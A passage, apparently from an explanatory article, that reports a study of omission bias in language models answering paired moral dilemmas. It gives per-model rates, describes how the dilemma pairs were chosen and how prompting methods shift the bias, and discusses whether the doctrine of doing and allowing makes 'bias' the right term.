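|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
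| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Lee and colleagues compared two sizes of model in three model families, and the larger model had less omission bias in each. But Gemini-2.0-Flash rarely chose inaction twice and often chose action twice, so a low rate of omission bias does not always mean that a model judges by outcomes.

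The rates are also higher than they would be for a typical dilemma. Lee and colleagues started with 657 pairs and had a language model answer each one from the standpoint of five ethical theories. They kept the pairs where at least two theories consistently favored opposite outcomes. Across the first eight models, the average rate of omission bias was about 30% on the pairs they kept and 12% on a sample of those they discarded.

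Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut average omission bias from 30% to 14%, though the rate of answering yes both times rose from 6% to 14%. Asking for a general moral principle first cut average omission bias to 21%, but raised it from 49% to 90% in Llama-3.1-8B. The average rose to 40% when the models gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and to 57% when they imagined the reversed version of the dilemma. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already said no may then rationalize that answer.

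Whether "bias" is the right word depends on whether the doctrine of doing and allowing is true. If each outcome harms someone, a machine that strictly followed the do-no-harm rule for plans would refuse to bring about either one, so it would answer no both times in every such pair and get the worst possible score. Lee and colleagues say their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

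The doctrine is a weaker defense in some of the other pairs. In one, you owe money to a relative who has become rich while you struggle. In the first version you have not begun to repay it, and in the second you have scheduled a transfer that will go through tomorrow unless you cancel it. Answering no both times means keeping the money in the first version and paying it in the second. You scheduled the transfer yourself, so letting it go through is hardly leaving matters to someone else, and whether you have scheduled a transfer seems a poor reason to keep or break a promise.
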